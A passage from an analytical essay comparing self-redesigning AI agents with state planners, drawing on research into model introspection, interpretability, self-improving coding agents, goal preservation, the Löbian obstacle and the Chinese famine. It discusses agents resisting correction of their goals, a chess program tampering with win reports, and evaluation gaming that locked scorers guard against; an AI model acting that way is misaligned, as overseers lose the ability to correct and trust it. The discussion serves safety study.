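The logician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result, his second recursion theorem. If a procedure f always finishes and turns the text of any program into the text of another, then some program e behaves exactly as f(e) does. For example, if f turns a text into a program that prints that text, e prints its own text and is therefore a quine. A programmer can thus write "get my own code and do such-and-such with it", and the theorem guarantees that a program that does so exists. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use the theorem to construct a program that obtains its own code, simulates it for at most T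 steps, scores the result and writes out a modified version. The step limit guarantees that the simulation ends.

Kleene's recursion theorem shows that, in principle, self-reference alone doesn't stop a program from having and running its whole code. An agent on an ordinary computer usually doesn't need the theorem, because it can read its code from a disk. The theorem also doesn't help the agent understand the code or see in advance what it will do. If each simulated step takes ten real ones, an agent that simulates its next hour in full will need ten hours to finish.

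Today's language models are even further from self-knowledge. Zhang and colleagues find no established evidence that deployed models can read and control their own parameters, which are far too numerous to fit into the text a model takes in at once. An agent built around a model could run analysis programs on the parameter file if it had access. It would then be studying itself as outside researchers do, with the same tools and difficulties.

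An agent that can read its own code may still be unable to tell whether a change would help. Zhang and colleagues use Rice's theorem to prove that no general test for improvement exists. Suppose a checker could always tell correctly whether any given program was better than the present one. For any program P, we could write a successor that first runs P, discards the result, and then behaves like a version already known to be better. This successor is an improvement if P finishes, but not if P runs forever, because it then never gets past running P. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for every case.

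This rules out a checker that is right about every possible change, but an agent can still be sure about many particular changes. It can prove, for instance, that a faster sorting routine returns the same lists as the old one. It can also refuse any change that it doesn't know how to check. Zhang and colleagues instead judge a successor only by what it does within T steps, which a finite run can always establish. This test misses a fault at step T + 1, just as the German spruce would have passed a test that lasted one eighty-year rotation.

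The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a real agent, because a real agent's memory is finite. In principle, someone could follow a finite machine, cut off from outside input, through its states until it stopped or repeated itself. But 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so this check can be impractical even though it is logically possible. An outside auditor or a government ministry has no general test for improvement either, so undecidability can't show that an agent is worse placed than a state.

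An agent that approved only what it could prove would also want to prove that whatever its successor proves is true. If the successor reasons from the same axioms, the agent would have to prove that its own axioms never lead to a falsehood. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that no consistent system of the relevant kind can prove this about itself. Zhang and colleagues settle for approximate trust in the successor over the same T steps.

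### What language models can report about themselves

These theorems concern what is possible for programs in general. Experiments have tested how much some existing language models know about themselves, with mixed results.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested separately what a model's internal activity contains and what the model can report. They used OLMo 3, a family of models whose developers publish copies from every stage of training. As the model read nine short numbered sentences, the researchers added the same pattern to its internal activity at every word of one sentence, leaving the text unchanged. They then asked the model which sentence they had altered. They also trained a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier, to identify the altered sentence from the model's activity just before it answered.

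After the 32-billion-parameter model had trained on 8.4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the probe was right 98.3 percent of the time. The model's own answers were right 11.1 percent of the time, the same as guessing among nine sentences. In the released base model, the figures were 99.1 percent for the probe and 89.6 percent for the model's answers. Early in training, then, the model held information that an outsider could read almost perfectly but the model could not report. This is a very clear case of tacit knowledge inside a single mind, though further training made most of that knowledge reportable.

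The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because the probe learned from 288 labelled examples each time and the model had none. The result also depends on where the disturbance enters. When Rubin and colleagues introduced it at layer 6 of the released model instead of layer 0, the model's answers were right only 37.7 percent of the time. The good scores may mean little, since this information is very easy to extract. A probe found the right sentence 37.2 percent of the time even in an untrained model with random parameters. Being able to locate a crude disturbance doesn't necessarily mean that a model has access to how it reasons.

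Identifying a disturbance is harder than locating it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested models made by the AI company Anthropic with a method called concept injection. To isolate a concept such as text in capital letters, he recorded a model's internal activity on an example of it and subtracted the activity on a control text. He then told the model that he might inject a concept, added the difference to its activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked if it noticed anything. The best models he tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both released in 2025, detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time when he injected it at a suitable layer and strength. They did so before they had written anything that could have revealed the concept.

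In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into a model's answer where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model replied that the word was an accident. When he also planted the concept of bread in the model's earlier activity, it replied that the word was intended. So the model seems to consult its past states, which is real but limited self-knowledge. However, anyone who can alter those states can also alter its account of what it meant to do. Lindsey calls failures of introspection "the norm". The most capable models he tested did best, so newer ones may well do better.

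Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test on two large open models with 821 concepts. One model, Qwen, reported an injection in up to 54 percent of coherent trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14 percent. When it named the wrong one, it said "apple" three times out of four, whatever the researchers had injected. They propose that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and then guess. They compare this with the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's account of human introspection, in which people notice a change in their own thinking and make up a plausible story about it.

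Part of the effect may be a tendency to agree. At one setting, Qwen also reported in 29 percent of trials that it felt as though it had hands. But Lederman and Mahowald found higher rates for the real question at the layers they relied on, and no false reports in the few dozen trials without an injection. An agent with this sort of self-knowledge could tell that something was wrong but not where. That could help it stop a bad redesign but would help little in planning a good one.

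The problem also appears in ordinary arithmetic, without any artificial disturbance. In 2025, as Inc. Russia reported, Anthropic researchers found that Claude adds numbers along parallel paths. For 36 + 59, an approximate path estimates the answer while an exact one works out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. It presumably learned this description from human writing and its actual method from practice. An agent that redesigned its arithmetic from this description would look for a carrying routine to improve. It might remove the approximate path as unnecessary, just as a reformer with an organization chart would have dismissed the East German factory's fixer.

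Evidence is mixed on whether a model knows itself better than an outside observer does. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues review, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, covering 21 models, researchers found no such advantage when models reported on their own knowledge of language. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent could keep a self-model, such as a file recording its abilities and typical failures. They also warn that such a file captures only a small part of the system, so an agent that uses it to optimise itself may neglect whatever it leaves out. Like the foresters' tables, the file would be a simplification that became dangerous when the agent rebuilt itself to match it.

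### How well tools can read a network

An agent that can't report how it works might still find out by examining its own parameters and activity. Researchers call this kind of work interpretability, and its progress gives some idea of how much such an agent could learn.

Two of the leading interpretability teams have stopped aiming for a complete account of how neural networks work. Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), described how the Google DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular practical problems. Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explained that the team had long sought a complete account but found it difficult, and now preferred work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's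 internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools for monitoring, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The team is in a hurry partly because the newest models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to how they work.

Wrong explanations may be a worse danger than missing ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and detected an apparent response to human emotions that was due to faulty statistics. The paper points out that several popular interpretability methods likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. Astral Codex Ten adds that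 different teams mapping the same model got different results, and that a feature apparently standing for "God" could respond to text with no logical connection to religion. An agent using such tools might become confident in a detailed but largely false account of itself. The paper recommends testing every explanation against definite alternatives, which an agent could also do.

More hopeful evidence comes from Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, whose work the blogger thezvi discusses in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata argues that large networks are much tidier than researchers had believed, and estimates from preliminary checks of one 32-billion-parameter model that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main function. thezvi regards this as an important advance but not a sign that researchers will soon solve interpretability.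 If the estimate holds up, it helps mostly with the dispersal inside the network. A list of every neuron's main function would be like a list of every worker's trade. A planner would find it valuable but couldn't learn from it how the factory copes when a delivery fails.

An agent is still much better placed than a ministry. It can run the same test on itself ten thousand times in a night, or switch off one component and see what stops working, and no official could do that to a village. It can also keep a skill it doesn't understand by copying the component that has it, and trials can improve it even if it has little self-knowledge. But these advantages come from being able to experiment easily, and an outside laboratory with a copy of the agent would have them too, so being the same mind adds rather little.

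### Who lives with the consequences

State planners knew too little, and they also escaped the effects of their plans. Collective farms were a disaster for the peasants. Yet Scott, in a passage DeLong quotes, admits that the farms may have failed at efficient production but served the Soviet state well enough, because they let it fix rural wages and take a large share of the grain.

Good intentions did not make up for what the state did not know about its people. Julius Nyerere, the president of Tanzania, moved about five million farmers and their families into villages between 1973 and 1976 to give them schools, hospitals and clean water. Nyerere did not have to farm there himself, but many of the people who did ended up on poor soil, too far from their fields to guard the crops, and crowding spread cholera and cattle disease.

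An agent that damages its own memory suffers the harm itself, whereas Stalin could exploit the peasantry to benefit the cities. The agent should therefore want to find and correct its mistakes. This is a real advantage over Stalin but a much smaller one over the German foresters, whose employers owned the trees and lost revenue when growth declined. A shared interest gives a planner a reason to look for harm, but the planner may still not see it. The foresters had every reason to want healthy forests, yet they didn't know they were exhausting the soil.

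The interest is also less fully shared than it appears, because the version of an agent that approves a change isn't the version that lives with it. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, the current program writes its successor's code and stops, and the successor then starts afresh. They also show how an agent can replace its own control code safely by storing the new code as inactive data, passing control to it, and only then overwriting the old code. Either way, the version that approved the change has stopped running before the effects appear. Similarly, the foresters who planted the first spruce were dead by the time the second crop did badly.

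How much this matters depends on how much the approving version cares about its successors. Suppose a change brings an immediate gain of 5 and then a loss of 1 for each of the next twenty versions, a net loss of 15. A version that counts only its own results will approve it. A version that gives each later version 80 percent of the weight of the one before will also approve it, since the twenty losses then add up to only about 4. At 90 percent, they add up to about 7.9, so it will refuse. The weight depends on the agent's goals, not on its being one agent over time. A redesign may change those goals, and the successor that bears the loss may then not consider it a loss.

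## When the redesign changes the one who judges it

An agent that redesigns itself may change the standards it later uses to judge the redesign. State planners mostly kept their standards while they changed other people's lives. Nyerere wanted good harvests and healthy families before he moved Tanzania's farmers into villages, and he still wanted them afterwards. The cholera and the unguarded crops were therefore failures by his own standards, and outsiders could see them too.

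This difference counts against the agent. It makes the fifth link in the failure chain worse, because an agent whose standards have shifted may see the damage and not regard it as damage. It also affects the sixth link, because an agent that approves of what it has become has no reason to go back, even if it has kept a copy of its earlier self.

### Abilities, methods and goals

How serious the problem is depends on what the agent changes about itself. An agent that keeps a hospital's records, for example, changes an ability if it learns to read doctors' handwriting. It changes a method of evaluation if it stops checking its entries against the paper originals and counts an entry as correct whenever two language models agree on it. It changes a goal if it comes to prefer records that are quick to search over accurate ones.

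After the first change, the agent can still use the old check to see whether the new version makes fewer mistakes. After the second, it still wants accurate records but may be wrong about whether it has them, because two models can misread the same doctor's sevens in the same way. After the third, it may know exactly how many entries are wrong and not care. In the last two cases, an inspector who compared the records with the paper would find the errors, but only an agent that still wanted accuracy would have a reason to act on the inspector's report.

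In practice, methods and goals are hard to separate. If an agent works only towards what its test rewards, a faulty test has much the same effect as a faulty goal until someone notices the fault.

### Systems that revise their own tests

Some systems already revise their methods of evaluation, but under a final judge they cannot change. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches for better programs and rewrites its search method as it goes. For each task it receives a starting program, an official scorer and at most 100 attempts. Between batches of attempts, it can change how it chooses programs to develop, which ones it keeps, how it tests them and how it works out why progress has stalled. It revised itself on all 21 tasks, typically about eleven times on each. On all ten contest programming problems, it got the best results of the four systems compared.

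Several of the rules and checks the agent wrote to judge its own work were faulty. In one contest problem, its rule for choosing which programs to keep was reversed, so it kept the five weakest. The agent noticed that strong programs were disappearing, corrected the rule and restored a discarded program, from which the final winner descended. In a puzzle about building trees from sliding tiles, the agent wrote a check to catch new versions that completed fewer trees. The check never flagged any, because it counted every legal answer as a completed tree. Once corrected, it caught a version that completed twelve fewer. In a database task, the agent made a sign error in a formula for comparing possible gains. It never discovered the error, so it kept directing work on its best programs away from improvements in speed.

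The official scorer limited the harm from all three faults. A bad internal test could waste attempts, but it could not make a weak program count as good, because the agent had to return the program with the highest official score. The scorer did not detect the faults, though. The agent found the first two by comparing what its rules had done with what they were supposed to do, which was possible because its aim had stayed the same.

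The official scorer was also wrong at times. In one task, the agent had to write faster code for graphics chips. The scorer recognised code in a language called Triton only if a particular line began at the left margin, so it gave the first three programs zero. The agent ran them properly and found that all three were correct and one was 1.5 times as fast as the standard version, so it kept them as parents and told later workers where to put the line. An agent that could judge only by the official score would have discarded its best early ideas.

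Ahmed and colleagues showed that an agent can repair some of its own tests. But they ran each task only once and often applied several revisions together, so we can't tell from their results how much any one revision helped.

*Hyperagents* reports a similar repair. Its agent had to predict whether conferences had accepted or rejected research papers. One version predicted acceptance for 99 percent of them and was right 49 percent of the time. The agent had written code to detect this kind of lopsided answer, and after a correction its accuracy rose to 63 percent. It could tell that something was wrong because the conferences' real decisions stayed fixed. If it had been free to define a good decision for itself, it might have seen nothing wrong with accepting nearly every paper.

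The designers keep the evaluator out of the agent's reach partly to "prevent evaluation gaming". In a side experiment, they let the newest agent write the rule for choosing which versions become parents of new ones, starting from random choice. The best agents averaged 0.491 on two kinds of test task, against 0.428 with random choice throughout and 0.532 with the designers' own rule. With five runs of each, none of these differences was statistically significant. The scores still came from outside, so no agent chose its own standard of success.

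### Why a rational agent would protect its goals

An agent free to change its goals might still choose not to. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system also pursue it. An agent that wants to cure malaria has a reason not to become one that wants to collect stamps, because it would then stop trying to cure malaria.

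Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their model, a utility function assigns the agent a utility between 0 and 1 at each step. The agent values a future by adding up these utilities, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent can also replace its utility function or the policy it uses to choose actions.

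The three kinds of agent differ in how they value a future in which they have changed. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but predicts its future actions as if the change would not affect them. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but accounts for how the change would affect its actions.

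Their example is a chess program that discovers it can set its own utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. Suppose it now wins 60 percent of its games and would win only 10 percent if its utility no longer depended on winning. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a steady utility of v per game adds up to v/(1 − 0.9), or 10v.

| Kind of agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | What it does |
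|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either, by chance |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps the goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions, that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself. It may rewrite its code to run faster, for example, because that does not reduce what it expects to achieve. The proof assumes that the agent starts with the best possible policy, knows how each change would affect its later behaviour, and always takes the best action. It also assumes that neither the agent's utility nor the world's response to it depends on whether it has modified itself.

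"Harmless" here means only harmless by the agent's original goals, so if the designers wrote those goals badly, the agent will preserve the mistake and resist correction. If they meant it to learn its values gradually, it will want to stop learning. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess program tampering with the software that reports who won, since that changes the evidence without changing the goal. Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well by their first utility function. The theorem is best read as a specification for an agent that keeps its goals, and it gives no reason to think that the agents people build will meet it.

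Small departures from the specification can matter a great deal. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent that is realistic in every other way but sometimes takes an action slightly worse than the best one, by at most ε. They show that after t steps of possible self-modification, the value it stands to lose from then on can be as large as

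ε/γ^(t−1),

up to the most there is to lose, which is 1/(1 − γ). With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, the loss can reach about 0.1 by step 23, 1 by step 45, and the full 10 by step 67.

The cause is discounting. At the first step, a loss that begins 66 steps later counts for about a thousandth of its size. An agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 may therefore approve a change that will ruin everything from step 67 on. If it could not modify itself, it would choose again at each step with the same small tolerance, and the errors would not build up. The more heavily an agent discounts the future, the sooner this ruin can begin; with γ at 0.5, it takes about nine steps.

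Other kinds of mistakes do not grow like this. If an agent always does what it judges best but has slightly wrong goals or beliefs, the power to modify itself does not increase its worst-case loss. It keeps acting on those almost correct goals and beliefs, and never chooses a change that looks worse according to them. Tětek and colleagues calculate worst cases, and assume that the agent can make any change at any time and that nobody can correct it. The theory cannot rule out these outcomes, but it does not predict that a typical agent would reach them.

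### Trusting a better reasoner

An agent might try to avoid even small errors by accepting only changes it can prove safe. But because of Löb's theorem, it can't prove in general that whatever a successor with the same axioms proves is true.

The lack of a guarantee matters most when the successor is the better reasoner. The agent can't check such a successor's actions one by one in advance, because it can't foresee which proofs the successor will find. It can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. So the agent can vouch for the successor's conclusions only when it can prove them itself, and then it gains nothing from a better successor.

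Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. The agent can get around it by adopting the guarantee as an extra axiom, but it can then trust only a successor with fewer axioms, so each generation has less to reason with than the last. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed in 2014 that if the rule is loosened so that an agent trusts its successors too readily, it can put off an important task forever, because each version correctly proves that the next one will be satisfied that the task will get done.

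People can't prove that their successors will reason soundly either, so the obstacle doesn't leave an agent worse off than a government. But it removes the safest way to protect a goal through an upgrade. The agent must accept some changes on evidence, which leaves room for small errors.

### The murder pill

Alexander's post *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* shows how small changes in values can add up without anyone making an obvious mistake. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die. The next offer is a million dollars for a pill that would make him 1 percent less reluctant to kill. With 99 percent of his pacifism, he would still hurt nobody, and he could save lives with the money, so he accepts.

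The offer is then repeated. Gandhi might decide after careful thought that he can safely take five pills, but a Gandhi with 95 percent of the original reluctance decides about the sixth. This Gandhi cares a little less about staying peaceful and is comfortable with dropping to 90. The Gandhi at 90 is comfortable with 85, and the series ends with him killing everyone he meets.

In the post, each pill removes 1 percent of Gandhi's original pacifism, so a hundred pills would leave him with none. If each pill instead removed 1 percent of whatever was left, his pacifism would decline more slowly. After n pills he would keep 0.99ⁿ of it, which is 90 percent after 10 pills, half after 69, about 37 percent after 100 and 5 percent after 300.

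Suppose two judges both reject any change that would leave less than 95 percent of the pacifism they want to protect. If the original Gandhi judges every step, he measures against the pacifism he started with, so he allows five pills, which leave 95.1 percent, and refuses the sixth, which would leave 94.1 percent. If the latest Gandhi judges each step, he measures against his current pacifism. Every pill leaves 99 percent of that, so he never refuses. The judges disagree from the sixth pill on, although both follow the rule and measure each step correctly.

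Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent would foresee the whole series of pills and judge it by its present values, and Gandhi could do the same and refuse the first pill. But the theorem doesn't cover his case, because it assumes that the world responds in the same way whether or not the agent has modified itself, and here someone pays Gandhi for the modification. Even a perfectly realistic agent may accept a change of values if, by its current values, the reward does more good than the change does harm. To judge this, it has to predict correctly how many more pills its successors will take. An agent's values may also change without its agreement. If it retrains itself for some other purpose, it may come to care less about something as a side effect, as happened when further training weakened language models' safety training.

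The post's remedy is a fence, a limit that Gandhi commits to in advance. He swears to take only five pills, or hands his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. This beats refusing outright, because he gets five million dollars and keeps nearly all of his pacifism. The arrangement with the friend is stronger than the oath alone. After five pills, Gandhi is at 95 percent and would like to move the fence to 90 and swear a new oath there, but the friend has taken no pills and holds something Gandhi still wants.

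### When a fixed judge is worse

The calculation measures how far values have moved, but not whether they have got worse. A slaveholder who slowly turned against slavery would also have looked to his younger self like a man losing his principles. If the younger man could have bound his older self to his original values, he would have prevented a moral improvement. An agent that judges every redesign by the values it started with will reject all large changes to them, good and bad, and this is likely to do more harm the longer the agent lasts.

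One way to separate the two is to ask why the values changed. Gandhi learns nothing about violence from the pills, and the money would be just as attractive if pacifism were right. The slaveholder may have come to see how much the people he owned suffered. If he already thought suffering mattered, his younger self might have reached the same conclusion from the same evidence. An agent could apply this test by showing the evidence to an earlier version of itself and asking whether it now agrees. A clever falsehood might persuade the earlier version, and a real improvement might depend on reasons it can't yet appreciate. The test is still better than measuring how far the values moved, because it can accept changes that come from learning and reject those made for a reward.

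Tětek and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of how good a fixed standard has to be. If an agent's goals are wrong by at most ε at each step, and it otherwise acts perfectly, it can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, that is 0.2 out of a possible 10. An agent with the right goals and an equally small error in its choices could lose all 10 by modifying itself. But an agent whose fixed goals are wrong by 0.5 can also lose all 10. A slightly wrong fixed standard is therefore much safer than one that can drift, but a badly wrong one gives no protection.

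A fixed outside judge makes most sense where people can say what they want more easily than they can produce it. A test suite for a sorting program is one example, since anyone can check that a list is in order. A fixed judge makes less sense for a broad aim such as running a hospital well, because any standard written today will probably leave out something that matters, and the agent may be the first to discover it.

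A middle course is to let other people, but not the agent, change the judge. The rule about Triton's left margin was a simple mistake, and the maintainers of the scorer could correct it without giving the agent any power over its own marks. The agent would need a way to report the fault, and it had measurements to support its complaint. This works less well if the agent has taken the outside standard as its own final goal, because a realistic agent would then resist the correction. An agent that treats the score as evidence of what people want is easier to correct, though it still needs good reasons to believe the score is wrong before acting against it.

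### Planners remade by revolution

A revolution can replace a state's planners and their standards together, so revolutionary states most resemble an agent that changes its own judge. The Soviet Union is an example. In 1921 the Bolsheviks treated revolt and hunger as reasons to change course, but by 1932 Stalin was treating them as signs of sabotage. When the 1937 census counted about 162 million people, many millions fewer than his public claims had implied, he suppressed the results and had leading statisticians arrested. A second census two years later gave a figure more to his liking. The state had changed how it judged its plans as well as the plans themselves, and to that extent it differs from a self-redesigning agent only in degree.

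But the revolution did not change everyone. Soviet peasants still wanted bread and their own cow, whatever the party counted as success, and the private plots survived because of this. In China, the party defended collective farming for years. After Mao died in 1976, villagers in some provinces divided the fields among households again, and harvests rose. In 1981 the party formally admitted that the Great Leap Forward had been a serious mistake. People who had never adopted the planners' standards had kept their old ones for over twenty years, and could act on them when the leadership changed.

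Japan's new rulers after 1868 also replaced many of the old government's standards, but outsiders still judged one important result. The rulers wanted the Western powers to give up the unequal treaties that the previous government had signed. Foreign governments had to agree, which took until the 1890s. Those governments were harsh and self-interested, and knew little about Japanese farming, but their judgement was valuable because the reformers could not rewrite the standards behind it.

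An agent that changes its goals may have no such remainder. If a redesign reaches every part that holds the old concern, no part of the agent will still have it. The people who rely on the agent can keep the old standard, much as the villagers did, if they can still see how the agent is performing and refuse it something it needs. A stored early version would also keep the standard, but only if someone runs it and lets its verdict affect what happens.

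## How fast feedback is, and what it measures

Even a judge with sound standards has to find out what a change has done. An agent seems much better able to do this than a state. It can edit its code in the morning and have a benchmark score by noon, whereas German foresters waited eighty years for one crop of spruce. If the forests declined because the foresters learned the results too late, quick feedback would break the failure chain at its fifth link, correction.

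But "fast feedback" conflates three properties. Feedback delay is the time between making a change and being able to observe the harm it does. Coverage is the share of what matters about a system that its feedback measures. Honesty is how well the reports that reach the planner match what happened. A thermometer in a pot of soup responds within seconds and is accurate, but it doesn't measure how salty the soup is.

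How long a harm goes unnoticed depends partly on what people measure. The harm to the German forests took about a century to appear in the timber figures, but foresters would probably have seen it decades earlier if they had measured the soil as carefully as the trunks.

### Yearly harvests in the Great Leap Forward

The Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's 1958 campaign to rapidly industrialise China and collectivise its farms, failed in a different way. Harvests came every year, so the state never had to wait long for news of a bad one. Yet the famine of 1959 to 1961 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people.

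In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) estimate that the grain left in the countryside in 1959, after the state had taken its share, came to about 2,329 calories per person per day. They put the average needed to prevent deaths at no more than 804 calories, so the villages as a whole had almost three times that amount. A famine on this scale could therefore have happened only if the food was distributed very unequally.

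Meng and colleagues then compared 19 provinces and found that death rates were higher where farmers grew more grain per person, but only during the famine. Officials had inflated the harvest figures, so the researchers estimated each harvest from weather, soil, land area and rural population. They also checked the pattern county by county with the 1990 census. In counties with good growing conditions, unusually few people born in the famine years were still alive.

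Their explanation is the way the state collected grain. It set each region's deliveries in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from productive regions. Verifying a harvest often took more than a year, so in practice the targets relied on figures at least two years old. Meng and colleagues illustrate the effect with two farming regions and a city that each need 100 tons of food. The government expects a bad harvest one year in five and fixes deliveries so that everyone gets the same amount on average.

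| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Fixed delivery | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Harvest in a bad year | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Left to eat in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the bad year the country grows 336 tons and needs only 300, but region A, which grew the most, goes hungry. A government that adjusted deliveries after the harvest could have given each place 112 tons.

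To test this on the real provinces, Meng and colleagues calculated the harvest the government would have expected by projecting the harvest from two years earlier at the recent growth rate. Between 1954 and 1964, death rates were roughly normal where the actual harvest matched or beat this expectation, and rose where it fell short. They estimate that inflexible procurement explains 32 to 43 percent of the famine deaths, which leaves more than half to other causes. The calculation is rough and can't separate the effect of taking too much grain from that of sending relief too late.

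Local leaders underreported the harvest to keep grain for their villages or themselves, and overreported it when they had targets to meet or wanted promotion. Mao and his followers also refused to believe reports of poor harvests. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, raised the possibility of famine in July 1959, but the government ignored his warning when it procured grain that autumn. It began to respond systematically only in the summer of 1960, after a large share of the deaths had occurred.

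Meng and colleagues point out that fixed deliveries gave officials less reason to lie about the harvest, because their reports didn't change how much the state took. This protected the state from false reports, but it also meant ignoring true ones. Designers make a milder version of the same tradeoff when they lock an agent's official scorer, since that also locks in the scorer's mistakes.

### Counting delay in changes

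A planner who keeps making changes before seeing the results of earlier ones may build many of them on a mistake. The number of further changes the planner makes before the harm shows is roughly the feedback delay divided by the time between changes.

| Case | Feedback delay | Time between changes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| German spruce | 100 years | 80 years | 1.25 |
| Chinese grain targets | 2 years | 1 year | 2 |
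| Agent with a fault that its benchmark detects | 1 hour | 1 day | 0.04 |
| Agent with a fault that takes 100 days to show | 100 days | 1 day | 100 |

The agent in the last row gets feedback 365 times sooner than the foresters did, but by then it has made eighty times as many changes as they had, and about a hundred of its later edits depend on the fault. Quick editing can therefore increase the delay that matters for correction, which is the number of changes made before feedback arrives.

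Suppose an agent starts leaving dates out of its summaries of old records, and this causes no trouble until three months later, when someone needs a date to settle a dispute. By then the agent may have rewritten its planning, search and filing to work with the shorter summaries, and putting the dates back could break all three. The agent also has to work out which of a hundred edits caused the trouble, whereas the foresters had made one very large change.

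Faults also pile up. If one edit in fifty contains a fault that takes 100 days to show, an agent that edits itself daily will have about two undiscovered faults at any time, and one that edits itself ten times a day will have about twenty. At the foresters' pace, the same rate of mistakes gives an average of 0.025 undiscovered faults.

The ratio ignores the size of each change, and the agent's changes may be much smaller. Replanting a forest affects every tree in it, while a daily edit may alter a few lines that nothing else uses. The agent could also bring the ratio down to 1 by waiting 100 days after each edit, but it would lose most of the benefit of being quick. It would make more sense to wait only after edits likely to have slow effects, such as changes to memory or goals, and to continue immediately after others, such as a faster sorting routine.

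### What a quick score predicts

Some of the most important effects of an edit appear only in later versions. A self-editing agent needs to be good at its tasks and at producing better successors, but a benchmark directly measures only the first. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) tests how well an agent's benchmark score predicts its ability to produce better successors.

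The Huxley-Gödel Machine paper studies three systems in which coding agents edit their own code and form a family tree. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent favour parents that score well themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which the paper introduces, uses a lineage score: the number of tests passed by an agent and all its descendants, divided by the number they have taken. Suppose agent A passes 30 of 50 tests and its two children pass 20 of 50 each. Agent B passes only 20 of 50, but its two children pass 30 and 35 of 50. A's own score is higher than B's, 60 percent to 40, but its lineage score is lower, 47 percent to 57.

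After the searches finished, Wang and colleagues looked up the best average score that any descendant of each agent had reached. They then calculated the correlation between this score and each system's rating of the agent. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relation, and 0 would mean none.

| How the system rates an agent | 60 tasks from SWE-bench | Polyglot coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
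| Own score (Self-Improving Coding Agent) | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Own score (Darwin Gödel Machine) | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Score pooled over the lineage (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 0.778 | 0.626 |

Based on the squared correlations, an agent's own score accounts for only about 8 to 20 percent of the variation in how well its descendants did, and the lineage score accounts for 39 to 61 percent. To keep the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues excluded the agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant from the lineage score.

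These figures give more weight to ratings based on more tests. Without that weighting, the lineage score is only slightly better on the SWE-bench tasks, at 0.512 against 0.444 and 0.406, although its lead on Polyglot grows. The evidence that an agent's own score predicts poorly is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much better the lineage score predicts.

The lineage score also takes longer to get, because nobody can calculate it until an agent's descendants have taken some tests. The delay hardly matters when producing and testing a child takes a few hours. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used less computing time than its two rivals, and its final agent solved 34 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, while theirs solved 32 and 30. But if each version of an agent had to work for months before anyone could judge it, waiting for its descendants would bring back the foresters' problem of slow feedback.

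Wang and colleagues also prove that a system that knew exactly how well each lineage would do could make the same choices as Jürgen Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine. The proof assumes that the test environment resets every time, so an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it takes the test or what happened before. It also assumes that only the quality of the final agent counts and that finding proofs uses no resources.

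Schmidhuber's machine runs only once and can't start over after a mistake. It earns rewards while it runs, and searching for proofs takes time it could have used to earn more. An agent that runs a company's correspondence is in the same position, since it can't unsend a letter or win back a customer by starting again.

Resetting the environment also hides any harm that builds up from one trial to the next. If someone had restored the soil before each planting, every crop of spruce would have done as well as the first, and the foresters would never have found out that spruce was damaging the soil.

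### Losses outside the score

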